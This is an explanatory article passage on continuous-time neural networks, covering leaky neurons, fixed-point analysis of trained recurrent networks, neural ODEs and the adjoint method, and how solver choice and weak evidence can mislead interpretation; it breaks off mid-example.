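# Continuous-Time Neural Networks: Their Internal Dynamics and How Far They Can Be Interpreted

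## Networks whose state changes over time

Continuous-time neural networks compute by evolving an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The network updates these numbers repeatedly by a learned rule and computes its answer from their final values or from the path they take. Most other neural networks turn an input into an answer in one pass through a fixed stack of operations. The continuous-time family includes neural ordinary differential equations, liquid time-constant networks, networks of coupled oscillators, and the Continuous Thought Machine, which Sakana AI published in 2025.

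The idea is much older than those names. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, trace it to Hodgkin and Huxley, who described the firing of a nerve cell with four coupled differential equations, and to Hopfield, whose circuit-based networks solved optimisation problems by settling into a resting state. Funahashi and Nakamura later proved that a large enough continuous-time network can approximate any smooth dynamical system over a finite time. Beer showed that two neurons, depending on their weights, can settle into a single resting state, settle into one of two resting states, or cycle forever.

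These networks are appealing partly because they suit data that arrive at irregular times, and partly because people can watch a computation that is spread out over time. *Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes its network's internal process as "a natural avenue for interpretation". Judging that claim requires some background on networks and on evidence.

### Layers, loops and attention

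A feed-forward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and a five-layer network applies all five layers to every input, whether the input is easy or hard.

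Residual networks use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer produces x + f(x) instead of f(x). Engineers adopted them because they make deep networks easier to train. The formula can also be read as taking the current value and adding a change to it, which relates residual networks to differential equations.

A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly. It keeps a state, which is a vector of numbers carried from one step to the next, and at each step it computes a new state from the old one and the next input. For instance, to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the network only needs to store whether the count so far is odd or even, and to switch between the two whenever a one arrives. The state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, and the path of that point as the network runs is called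 its trajectory.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal has to travel back through every step and tends to shrink on the way. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network, or LSTM, of 1997 eases the problem with gates. Its memory cell c follows the rule

c_k = f_k · c_(k−1) + i_k · c̃_k

where k counts the steps. The forget gate f, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives, and the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate c̃ enters. The network computes both gates afresh at every step. With f at 0.99 the cell loses one per cent of its content per step; with f at 0.5 it loses half.

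Attention deals with a different problem, that of choosing among many stored items. Each item has a key, a vector that serves to find it, and a value, a vector that holds its content. The network produces a query q, and the operation compares q with every key:

o = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

K and V hold the keys and values, d is the width of the key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three items score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output o is the weighted average of their values. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) gives the version used in the Continuous Thought Machine, where one set of image features serves as both keys and values.

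Transformers, the dominant architecture for language, stack attention and feed-forward layers. They process input as tokens, which are small pieces such as word fragments or image patches. A static transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers and has no state that keeps evolving. Transformers that generate text are closer to recurrent networks because, as Darlow and colleagues point out, a model that generates intermediate text and takes it back as input gains a form of recurrence.

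### One leaky neuron

A differential equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes, usually as a function of its present value. For a single neuron with activity x, constant input I and time constant τ, a common choice is

dx/dt = −x/τ + I

The term −x/τ is a leak, which drains activity faster the more there is. If τ = 2, I = 1 and the neuron starts at x = 0, its activity first rises at a rate of 1. The rate has halved by the time x reaches 1, and at x = 2 the leak cancels the input and x stops changing. The value 2 is therefore a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is attracting, meaning that nearby states move towards it, because x rises when it is below 2 and falls when it is above 2.

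This equation has the exact solution x(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t/2)). The neuron reaches 1.26 after two time units, which is 63% of the way to 2, and 1.73 after four. The time constant is the time a neuron takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its resting value. Razzaq and colleagues put τ on the left-hand side, τ dx/dt = −x + I, so their neuron rests at I instead of τ times I, but it approaches that value at the same pace.

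With many neurons, x becomes a vector and the right-hand side becomes a vector field, a rule that gives the state's direction and speed of change at every point. When that rule contains a neural network, an exact solution is rarely available, so a numerical solver follows the trajectory in small steps. The simplest method, Euler's, multiplies the current speed by the step length and adds the result to the state. Four Euler steps of 0.5 take the leaky neuron through 0.5, 0.875 and 1.16 to 1.37, where the true value is 1.26. The method overshoots because it holds the speed constant during each step while the real speed is falling. Twenty steps of 0.1 give 1.28. Runge–Kutta methods sample the speed at several points within each step, and adaptive solvers adjust the step length to keep the estimated error under a limit. An adaptive solver may need only a few evaluations of the network on a smooth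 path, but Razzaq and colleagues put the number at hundreds or even thousands on a stiff one, where some parts move far faster than others.

Long steps can change the kind of behaviour a simulation shows. With Euler steps of 3, the neuron goes to 3, then 1.5, then 2.25, swinging above and below its resting value of 2. With steps of 4, it jumps between 0 and 4 forever. The exact solution of the differential equation does neither, because it climbs towards 2 and never passes it. The oscillation comes entirely from the solver, which matters because oscillations are often what researchers in this field are trying to explain.

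Several familiar networks can be written as Euler steps. A residual layer, x + f(x), is one step of length 1. Razzaq and colleagues show the same for the Elman network, the standard simple recurrent network of 1990. When the step length and time constant are both 1, the leak removes all of the old state and leaves only the new weighted input. In an LSTM, a forget gate with value f corresponds to a time constant of Δ/(1 − f), where Δ is the step length. In the four Euler steps above, each step of length 0.5 multiplied the old activity by 0.75, so the formula gives τ = 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2. A gate value of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of a hundred steps. Because the gates depend on the input, the time constant does too.

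### Three meanings of "continuous"

A network is continuous in the strict sense if a differential equation defines its state at every instant and the solver is only a way to compute that state. This has two testable consequences. First, replacing the solver with a more accurate one should not change the network's answers. Second, if the vector field is smooth and does not change with time, two trajectories can never cross, because the field would have to give two directions at the crossing point.

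In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained networks using solvers with different fixed step lengths. One task was to predict which of three valleys a particle slowed by friction would come to rest in. The trajectories were smooth and stayed apart after training with steps of 1/256, but crossed after training with steps of 1/8. On this task and on two standard image collections, networks trained with overly coarse steps also lost accuracy sharply when run with a finer solver, because their weights had adapted to the original solver's errors.

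Such a network is continuous only in a second, weaker sense. It is a discretised equation, a chain of finite steps that works at the step length used in training but does not correspond to a valid differential equation. Accuracy alone does not show whether a network is of this weaker kind. When Ott and colleagues tested each network with the solver used to train it, they saw no clear relation between step length and accuracy.

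The Continuous Thought Machine is not continuous in either sense. It updates its state in discrete steps, called internal ticks, while its input stays the same. The published version for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, updates 4,096 neurons for 50 ticks. The model has no underlying differential equation and no step length to shorten, so it has no state between one tick and the next. Darlow and colleagues use "continuous thought" to mean an internal timeline that is independent of the data. An ordinary recurrent network takes one step per word or video frame, but this one can take many steps on a single still image. It computes its answers from synchronisation, a running measure of how pairs of neurons are active together.

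The three kinds of network need different mathematics. The argument that trajectories cannot cross fails for a network whose state jumps from tick to tick. Fixed points exist in all three, but the test for whether they attract nearby states differs. Under the leaky neuron's equation, the state returns to 2 from any starting value, while under the Euler version it does so only if the step is shorter than 4. In larger networks, the usual way to run this test is linearisation, which approximates a nonlinear rule with a linear one near a fixed point.

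### Four grades of evidence

The evidence that researchers give for understanding a network varies widely in strength. Most of it falls into four grades, and Hannagan's study of the ImageNet machine contains all four.

| Grade | What the researcher has | Example from Hannagan |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | A plot that suggests an account | A travelling wave: activity peaks in one neuron after another in a regular order |
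| Probe | A simple classifier that reads a given quantity from the state | At the first tick, a probe picks the image's class out of 50 with 79% accuracy (chance is 2%) |
| Prediction | A correct forecast of the network's next step, or of its failure | A forecast of where attention goes next has a similarity of 0.996 to the truth; assuming no movement gives 0.948 |
| Intervention | A change inside the network that has the expected effect on its output | Freezing the attention query at its first value cuts accuracy from 72% to 48% |

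The closest published equivalent to this scale is Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies to research of this kind. The lowest rung holds associations, the next the effects of interventions, and the highest counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. Pictures, probes and forecasts from recorded activity all belong on the lowest rung. Forecasts still deserve more credit than probes, because a forecast made in advance can turn out wrong, whereas researchers train probes to succeed.

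Probes succeed rather easily. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field's unsolved questions, warns that they can work on activity with no causal link to the output. They may also detect information that was already in the input. Hannagan's probe reached 75% on the plain average of the image features, before any ticks had run, so the 79% is weak evidence of what the ticks add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, comparing their results with a baseline from control tasks, and then running a causal test.

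Interventions support the strongest claims. If removing a component changes the output, the component matters under the conditions tested, but Joshi and colleagues caution that this does not make it *the* mechanism. The change may also be a side effect of the intervention method, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, applies six different interventions to the same internal states. If removal changes nothing, another pathway may have compensated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) divides claims more finely, into six levels, and likewise separates the finding that a quantity is present from the finding that the network uses it.

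Pictures rank last as evidence because convincing ones are easy to produce. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review the history of saliency maps, coloured overlays that supposedly mark the parts of an image a network's decision depends on. Many of these maps looked nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. In another experiment, the maps helped people only slightly to predict the network's output.

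Smooth curves can also mislead because of how researchers plot them. Nobody can plot thousands of neurons directly, so researchers commonly use principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the activity varies most, and plot only those. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the result of applying this method to a random walk, a path whose every step is pure chance. Over n steps, the projection onto the k-th component at step t follows cos(πkt/n). Plotting the second component against the first gives an arch, and higher components give loops. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The same problem occurs in neural recordings. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that signals which merely change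 slowly yield oscillating components, and add that a related method, built to look for rotations, has found them where none exist.

Leaky neurons change gradually whatever they are computing, so their activity should be smooth even before training. The natural control is an untrained copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls, and takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found responses to human emotion in a dead fish. Hannagan compared trained and untrained versions of the Continuous Thought Machine with their memory held constant. Both had an attracting fixed point at nearly every tick he examined, which means the attraction comes from the architecture.

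Hannagan found that each tick's update contains a hidden chain along which activity passes and grows. The obvious explanation for the travelling wave is activity moving down this chain, but this does not appear to be correct. If it were, neurons further along the chain should peak later, yet the rank correlation between a neuron's place in the chain and the time of its peak was −0.08, which is practically no relation.

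## Explaining a recurrent network by its fixed points

The first continuous-time recurrent networks were small or regular enough for people to work out their behaviour on paper. They extend the leaky neuron by letting neurons drive one another:

τ_i dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j w_ij tanh(x_j) + I_i

Here w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and I_i is the external input to neuron i. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) counts the networks of Hopfield and of Funahashi and Nakamura among the founding works of the field. In Hopfield's networks, the connection between two neurons has the same strength in both directions. This restriction guarantees that a quantity called the energy falls along every trajectory, so the state always comes to rest instead of cycling. The designer chooses the weights so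 that the resting states are the desired memories or solutions. Funahashi and Nakamura's approximation theorem does not require symmetric connections, but it does not explain how any particular network works.

Beer asked which weights produce which behaviour in circuits of one or two neurons. In the equation above, with no input, a single neuron with feedback weight w settles at zero if w is 1 or less, and at either a positive or a negative value if w is larger. Two neurons oscillate if each excites itself with weight 2, the first excites the second with weight 2, and the second inhibits the first with weight −2. Activity in the first neuron raises activity in the second, which then suppresses the first, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

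Such reasoning became impractical once training could produce networks of a thousand neurons whose mechanism nobody had specified. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed a numerical method that searches for the fixed points of such a network, including those that do not attract nearby states, and describes the motion around each.

### Finding the points and reading their stability

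The researcher first runs the network on its task and saves a sample of the states it visits. Starting from each saved state, an optimiser then changes the state, leaving the weights alone, to reduce

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

where F(x) is the velocity of the state at x. The function q is half the squared speed, so it is zero only at fixed points. For a network that updates in ticks, the difference between a state and its successor takes the place of the velocity. Simply running a network will find its attracting fixed points, and running it backwards will find those that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Minimising q can find all three.

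The next step is to compute the Jacobian at each point. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix gives the change in neuron i's velocity, or in its next value, for a small change in neuron j. Small displacements from the fixed point along an eigenvector of the Jacobian grow or shrink without changing direction, and the eigenvalue gives the rate of growth. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and mean that the displacement also rotates.

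| What nearby states do | Differential equation | Network that updates in ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the point (attracting) | Every eigenvalue has a real part below 0 | Every eigenvalue has a size below 1 |
| Approach along some directions and leave along others (saddle) | Real parts on both sides of 0 | Sizes on both sides of 1 |
| Hardly move along one direction | One eigenvalue near 0 | One eigenvalue near 1 |
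| Circle around the point | A complex pair | A complex pair |

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with the system dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂. The origin is a saddle, with eigenvalues 0.37 and −1.37. At (1, ½) and (−1, −½) both eigenvalues are −1, so both points attract nearby states. For the cycling pair of neurons described above, with time constants of 1, the eigenvalues at zero are 1 ± 2i, so the state spirals outwards, turning by 2 radians per unit of time, until tanh flattens and limits its growth.

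The smallest useful discrete-time example is a single neuron whose value x becomes tanh(2x) at each step. It has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.957. With one neuron, the Jacobian is just the slope of the update rule. At 0 the slope is 2, so each step doubles any small displacement. Starting from 0.1, the value goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94. At ±0.957 the slope is 0.17, so each step removes about five-sixths of any small displacement. The neuron therefore stores one bit, as the sign of its value.

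An input pulse u, which changes the rule to tanh(2x + u) for one step, can flip the bit. If the neuron starts at 0.957, a pulse of −1.5 moves it to 0.39, and it then returns to 0.957. A pulse of −2 moves it to −0.08, just past the unstable point, and it then settles at −0.957.

### Three bits and fifty-one sine waves

Sussillo and Barak scaled this up to a network of 1,000 neurons with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally gives a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse until the next one arrives, and ignore the other two inputs. This three-bit flip-flop task requires eight memories.

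The researchers drove the network through all the transitions that flip one bit, took 600 states from those trajectories and minimised q starting from each. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attracting, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and trajectories that started just to either side of each saddle ended at different memories. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so a network may have fixed points that play no part in its task.

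To test the role of the saddles, Sussillo and Barak chose one transition and raised the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The trajectory came closer to the saddle with each step and, once the pulse was large enough, crossed to the other memory. This is good evidence that the saddle marks the threshold, but they varied only the input and did not move the saddle to see whether the threshold moved with it.

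The method also works for oscillations. A network of 200 neurons received a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies and had to produce a sine wave at that frequency. Each input had a fixed point in the middle of the cycle with exactly two unstable directions. The imaginary part of their eigenvalues, which gives the speed of rotation, closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases, even though the state stayed far from the fixed point. This match is stronger evidence than a loop in a plot of principal components, because a random walk can also produce a loop but would not be expected to match 51 frequencies.

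### A line of fixed points for judging reviews

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a more realistic task. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on three collections of reviews to read each review word by word and classify it as positive or negative.

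In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components held about 90% of the variance in activity. An untrained LSTM used many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve, an arrangement called a line attractor. The state falls quickly onto the line but can rest anywhere along it, so its position can store a continuous quantity, in this case how positive or negative the review has been so far. Words such as "great" and words such as "bad" push the state in opposite directions, and neutral words barely move it.

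The eigenvalues determine how long the network retains its judgment of a review. In a network that updates in steps, an eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln |λ|| steps, which is about 1,000 steps for λ = 0.999. The slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few directions can retain information from the beginning of a review to its end.

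On this account, the network does little more than add up positive and negative words. A bag-of-words model does the same by giving each word a fixed weight and ignoring word order. It scored 93.4% on Yelp against 95.1% for the LSTM, and it beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB film reviews. Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived four predictions from the line-attractor account and confirmed them, but they did not test the account by removing parts of the networks. Their linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

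Adding up the effects of individual words cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words in each review lowered accuracy by about 4%, to near the level of a bag-of-words model. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the network's state off the line and into a region where the next word has a different effect. The state returns to the line within five to ten words. Most of these excursions lie in a single plane.

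The researchers then removed the state's component in that plane at every step. The network could no longer handle negation but still added up positive and negative words, while removing a random plane had a negligible effect. They also gave the bag-of-words model similar short-lived modifiers, which raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63% and closed 90% of the gap to their best recurrent network (95.84%). The controlled intervention and the simple model's accuracy make this one of the better-supported explanations of a trained recurrent network. A plot of the top two principal components would not have shown the plane.

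According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N categories store their evidence on an attracting shape with N − 1 dimensions, so the line for two categories becomes a triangle for three.

### Changing inputs and slow points

A fixed point is defined only for a given input. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for the flip-flop task, whose input pulses are brief, and held it constant for the sine-wave task. They left analysis with time-varying inputs to later work.

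In the one-neuron memory, if u stays at any value above about 0.53, the neuron has only one fixed point, close to +1, and the negative memory no longer exists. A network that reads text receives a new input at every step, so fixed points computed with zero input describe a slightly different system from the one that is running. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average word as input and got the same results, but this is a weak check because the average word is almost identical to zero input. In the Continuous Thought Machine, the image stays the same, but Hannagan found that the fixed point still moves at every tick because the network's memory changes.

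A state can also slow down where there is no fixed point. With u at 0.55, the negative fixed point has just disappeared, but a state that starts where it was still slows to less than 0.01 per step as it passes −0.72. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost. They also trained a network of 100 neurons to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to store two numbers. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. The state drifted across the sheet over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, so the drift had little effect.

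Whether a point is slow enough to count therefore depends on the length of the task and on a cut-off the researcher chooses. The number of points also means little when they form a line or a sheet. The 500 points in the sentiment network are samples from a curve, so a longer search would have returned more.

### Do separate training runs agree?

Training starts from random weights, so a second run may solve the same task in another way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors across nearly all their networks and datasets, but they analysed only the best-performing networks. One exception, a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp, had an unstable oscillation instead. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a handful of solution types for each task it examined. In a two-neuron network, the initial connections determined which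 type emerged. Some differences appeared only when the researchers tested the networks outside their training range.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. They measured variation in behaviour, dynamics and weights, and report that networks with similar performance can differ strikingly in their internal workings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks with adaptive time constants. Different initial weights led to different internal structures, although a largely independent group of neurons for one of the rhythms appeared in most runs. The paper warns that researchers who analyse a single run may mistake a chance feature of that run for the mechanism.

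Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found much more agreement. They trained 40 ordinary networks per task, using ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. On the flip-flop task and a task that requires adding up one of two input streams, the ordinary networks all reached essentially the same solution. They then trained more networks with a penalty that applied when a linear formula could predict an ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity.

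The first penalised network performed the flip-flop task with no attracting fixed point at any of the eight outputs. Its state circled unstable points instead, and its outputs were slightly less clean. The task therefore does not require eight attracting points, although ordinary training tends to produce them. The disagreement with Huang and colleagues may come partly from the choice of tasks. Qian and Pehlevan studied only tasks whose usual solution relies on attractors, and they note that even ordinary training produces varied solutions on timing tasks.

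Their next study, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), suggests why ordinary training favours attractors. They analysed a linear network that receives one pulse and must reproduce the pulse's size after a fixed delay. Ordinary training tends to keep the weights small, which favours a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor. Keeping total activity small instead favours a chain, in which the signal passes through many directions and grows until it reaches the output at the right moment.

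We can learn almost nothing about how such a chain works from its fixed points. In the pure version that Qian and Pehlevan constructed, the only fixed point is zero, and with 100 neurons every eigenvalue gives a time constant of one-hundredth of the delay. The network reproduces the pulse on time, even though its eigenvalues suggest that it should lose the pulse almost at once. Eigenvalues describe how a displacement eventually decays, but not how it can temporarily grow first. The activity-saving networks were also the most sensitive to noise. The directions that held most of their activity were not the ones in which a small push changed the output most, so principal components would be a poor guide to their mechanism.

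## Neural ODEs

In a continuous-time recurrent network, every neuron leaks and sums its weighted inputs. Neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs, replace this fixed form with an entire neural network, which serves as the vector field. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced them as the limit of a residual network as the number of layers grows and each layer changes the state less.

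### From layers to a differential equation

Take a residual network with N layers and scale what each layer adds by 1/N:

x_(n+1) = x_n + (1/N) f(x_n, θ_n)

Here x_n is the state after n layers and θ_n holds the weights of the next layer. If each layer counts as a time step of length 1/N, then (x_(n+1) − x_n) divided by 1/N is the change in the state per unit of time. As N grows, and provided that neighbouring layers have similar weights, this ratio becomes a derivative:

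dx/dt = f(x, t, θ), for t from 0 to 1

For example, let f(x) = x and start at 1. One layer gives 2, two layers give 2.25, ten give 2.59 and a hundred give 2.70. The exact solution is e, about 2.718.

A neural ODE's input is the starting state x(0), and its output is the final state x(1), which a linear layer usually converts into a class or a number. The forward pass is a call to a numerical solver. With an adaptive solver, the user sets an error tolerance instead of a number of layers. A looser tolerance makes the solver faster but less accurate.

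Chen and colleagues replaced the six residual blocks of a small digit-recognition network with a neural ODE. The new network had a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million weights, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the original. The solver needed more evaluations as training went on, presumably because the learned flow became more complicated.

A plain neural ODE has no natural way to take in a stream of measurements, because the input only sets the starting state. Razzaq and colleagues list this among the limitations researchers recognised immediately. A later variant, the neural controlled differential equation, includes the path of the incoming data in the equation.

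### Gradients without a stored trajectory

Ordinary training keeps each layer's activations in memory until the gradient has passed back through that layer. For a 152-layer residual network and a batch of 128 ImageNet images, this takes about 22 GiB, a hundred times as much memory as the weights, as Sander, Ablin and Peyré report in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022).

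Chen and colleagues avoid the storage with the adjoint method, which comes from control theory. The adjoint a(t) = ∂L/∂x(t) measures how much the loss L would change if the state at time t changed slightly. It obeys a differential equation of its own:

da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂x

The solver first runs forward to x(1) and keeps only that final state, from which the loss gives a(1). A second solve then runs from t = 1 back to t = 0. It recomputes x(t) and a(t) together and accumulates the gradient for the weights on the way:

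dL/dθ = ∫₀¹ aᵀ (∂f/∂θ) dt

The adjoint method is easy to check when the state is a single number. Let dx/dt = θx and L = x(1), so that x(t) = x(0)e^(θt). The adjoint ends at a(1) = 1, which gives a(t) = e^(θ(1−t)). Since ∂f/∂θ = x, the integrand a(t)x(t) equals x(0)e^θ at every t, and so does its integral from 0 to 1. Differentiating x(1) = x(0)e^θ directly with respect to θ gives the same answer.

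Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but recomputing the trajectory takes extra computation. The original paper reported that the backward solve needed only about half as many evaluations as the forward solve. In 2026 Vanni and colleagues traced that figure to a bug in the experiment's logging, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8.

The recomputed trajectory can also be wrong, because running time backwards turns an attracting fixed point into a repelling one. For the leaky neuron with τ = 2, a small error in the final state grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 20 time units of backward simulation. Chen and colleagues did not run into this problem in practice, but if it arises, they suggest storing a few intermediate states and restarting the backward solve from each.

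### Why trajectories cannot cross

Trajectories of a smooth vector field that does not change with time cannot cross, and a network with finite weights and smooth units such as tanh gives a smooth field. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) points out that when f depends on time, two trajectories can pass through the same point at different times. They still cannot be at the same point at the same time, because the state at one moment determines the trajectory both before and after it.

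A neural ODE with a one-dimensional state cannot send x to −x, because its trajectories cannot meet, and the one going from −1 to 1 would have to meet the one going from 1 to −1. In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) trained a model on this task, and it sent every input to zero, the best compromise under squared-error loss. Kidger's *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives a classification version with points at −1, 0 and ½. No flow on the line can bring the outer two points to one side of a threshold and leave the middle one on the other.

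A second dimension removes the obstacle. Append a zero to x and let the field rotate the plane:

dx/dt = −πy, dy/dt = πx

After one unit of time, every point has made a half-turn about the origin, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have swapped places, each moving along its own half of the circle. Dupont and colleagues call models with such extra dimensions augmented neural ODEs.

In higher dimensions, a flow can stretch and bend space but cannot tear it. A disc that starts inside a ring stays inside it, so no straight line can separate the two afterwards. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* claims that a time-varying field can separate them without augmentation. This can be true for a finite sample of points, but not for whole regions with a linear readout, because a time-varying field also deforms the plane continuously and leaves the disc enclosed.

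In Dupont and colleagues' experiments, even a plain neural ODE in two dimensions eventually squeezed the inner points out through the gaps between the sampled ring points, but it learned slowly, needed many more solver evaluations and generalised poorly. An augmented model lifted the disc out of the plane. With equal numbers of weights, augmentation also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 53.7% to 60.6%.

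These limits do not rule out parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. There are finitely many strings of a given length, and a flow in two or more dimensions can steer that many points around one another. For two bits, let each bit be −1 or 1, and let u be their sum and v their difference. The strings with an even number of ones lie at (u, v) = (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the others lie at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and no straight line separates the two pairs. If u stays constant and v grows at speed u², then after one unit of time the even strings have reached v = 4, the odd ones have not moved, and the line v = 3 separates them. A network whose state was only the number of ones, represented as a point on a line, would fail for the same reason as in Kidger's example.

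### When the solver becomes part of the model

Two Euler steps of 0.5 on the half-turn take (1, 0) to (1, 1.57) and then to about (−1.47, 3.14), whereas the exact result is (−1, 0). Even a hundred steps end near (−1.05, 0). A model solved with steps as large as 0.5 does not compute the flow its equation describes.

Training can hide the error by adapting the weights to it. Suppose a model trained with two Euler steps of 0.5 learns the field dx/dt = −2x − 2y, dy/dt = 2x − 2y. Its two steps take (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (−1, 0), which is a half-turn. The exact flow of the same field spirals inwards and takes (1, 0) to about (−0.06, 0.12). A researcher who analysed the differential equation would find eigenvalues of −2 ± 2i at the origin and correctly conclude that the equation has an attracting fixed point there. But the model computes its answers with the Euler steps, and each step is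 a quarter-turn that keeps every state at the same distance from the origin.

Ott and colleagues propose checking a model by switching to a more accurate solver, which would detect this case. For each dataset, they found a critical step size below which accuracy no longer depended on the solver. It was smaller for two standard image collections than for their synthetic tasks, and the Runge–Kutta method allowed longer steps than Euler's. Their training algorithm repeats the check every 50 training steps and shortens the solver's step if accuracy drops. A model can pass the check even if its trajectories are inaccurate, because a classifier assigns the same class to many nearby states, so two solvers can follow different paths and still produce the same class.

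Sander and colleagues ask whether a residual network follows a differential equation at all. They prove that the gap between the network's states and the solution of a matching neural ODE is at most proportional to C/N, where C is the largest acceleration along the path and N is the number of layers. Extra layers close the gap only if C does not grow with N, which requires neighbouring layers to behave alike. In one counterexample, the weights θ alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds θ²/N to the state. The residual network adds 1 in total, whatever its depth. In a neural ODE that moves steadily from each weight to the next, the weight passes through zero every time, so the total is only 1/3.

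*Do Residual Neural Networks Discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* proves that residual networks with linear layers can converge to a neural ODE as depth grows. This happens if the initial loss is small and neighbouring layers start out similar. The layers then stay similar throughout training, and the gap between the network and the neural ODE shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of layers. The paper leaves the nonlinear case open. In its experiments, the adjoint method failed when applied to a 23-block stage of a standard 101-layer network trained on ImageNet. It worked on much deeper networks, and fine-tuning one with 100 blocks per stage raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%.

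The adjoint method does not need smoothness across layers, so its success does not show that very deep networks follow smooth flows. Sander and colleagues' bound on the method's error holds even when neighbouring layers differ sharply, provided that each changes the state only slightly. The assumption that an ordinary residual network follows a flow therefore needs to be tested for each network, as it does for transformers, which also have skip connections.

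Residual networks with small steps share the limitations of flows. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) proves that if the steps are small enough and the hidden layers are no wider than the input, the output has no critical points (points where it is flat in every direction). The network therefore cannot score the centre of a disc higher than everything around it. With larger steps, the states can jump past one another.

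### What the learned field has to do with the true one

When the state has two dimensions, researchers can draw the vector field as arrows and follow the trajectories by eye. For larger states, they have to plot a projection. Chen and colleagues trained a neural ODE with a four-dimensional hidden state on 1,000 noisy spirals, half of them clockwise. In a plot of two of the four dimensions, the hidden trajectories formed two clusters, one for each direction of rotation. Changing one coordinate of the starting state turned the decoded spiral from clockwise to anticlockwise. This shows that the starting state controls the direction, but the learned field may still differ from the rule that generated the spirals.

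Very different fields can fit the same data. If the data contain only starting points and end points, a clockwise half-turn fits them as well as an anticlockwise one, and one measurement midway would distinguish the two. Ott and colleagues met the same problem in their task with the particle and the three valleys. The true field has an attracting point for each valley. The trained model classified accurately, but its field had no attracting points and only pushed the three classes into different regions, so its fixed points would not have shown where the particle stops.

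Measurements along the trajectory constrain the vector field much more. In *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) prove that unlimited, noise-free data determine a neural ODE's vector field uniquely if and only if the data include every component of the state.

They illustrate the effect of a hidden component with two variables:

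dX₁/dt = −aX₁ + bX₂, dX₂/dt = cX₁ − dX₂

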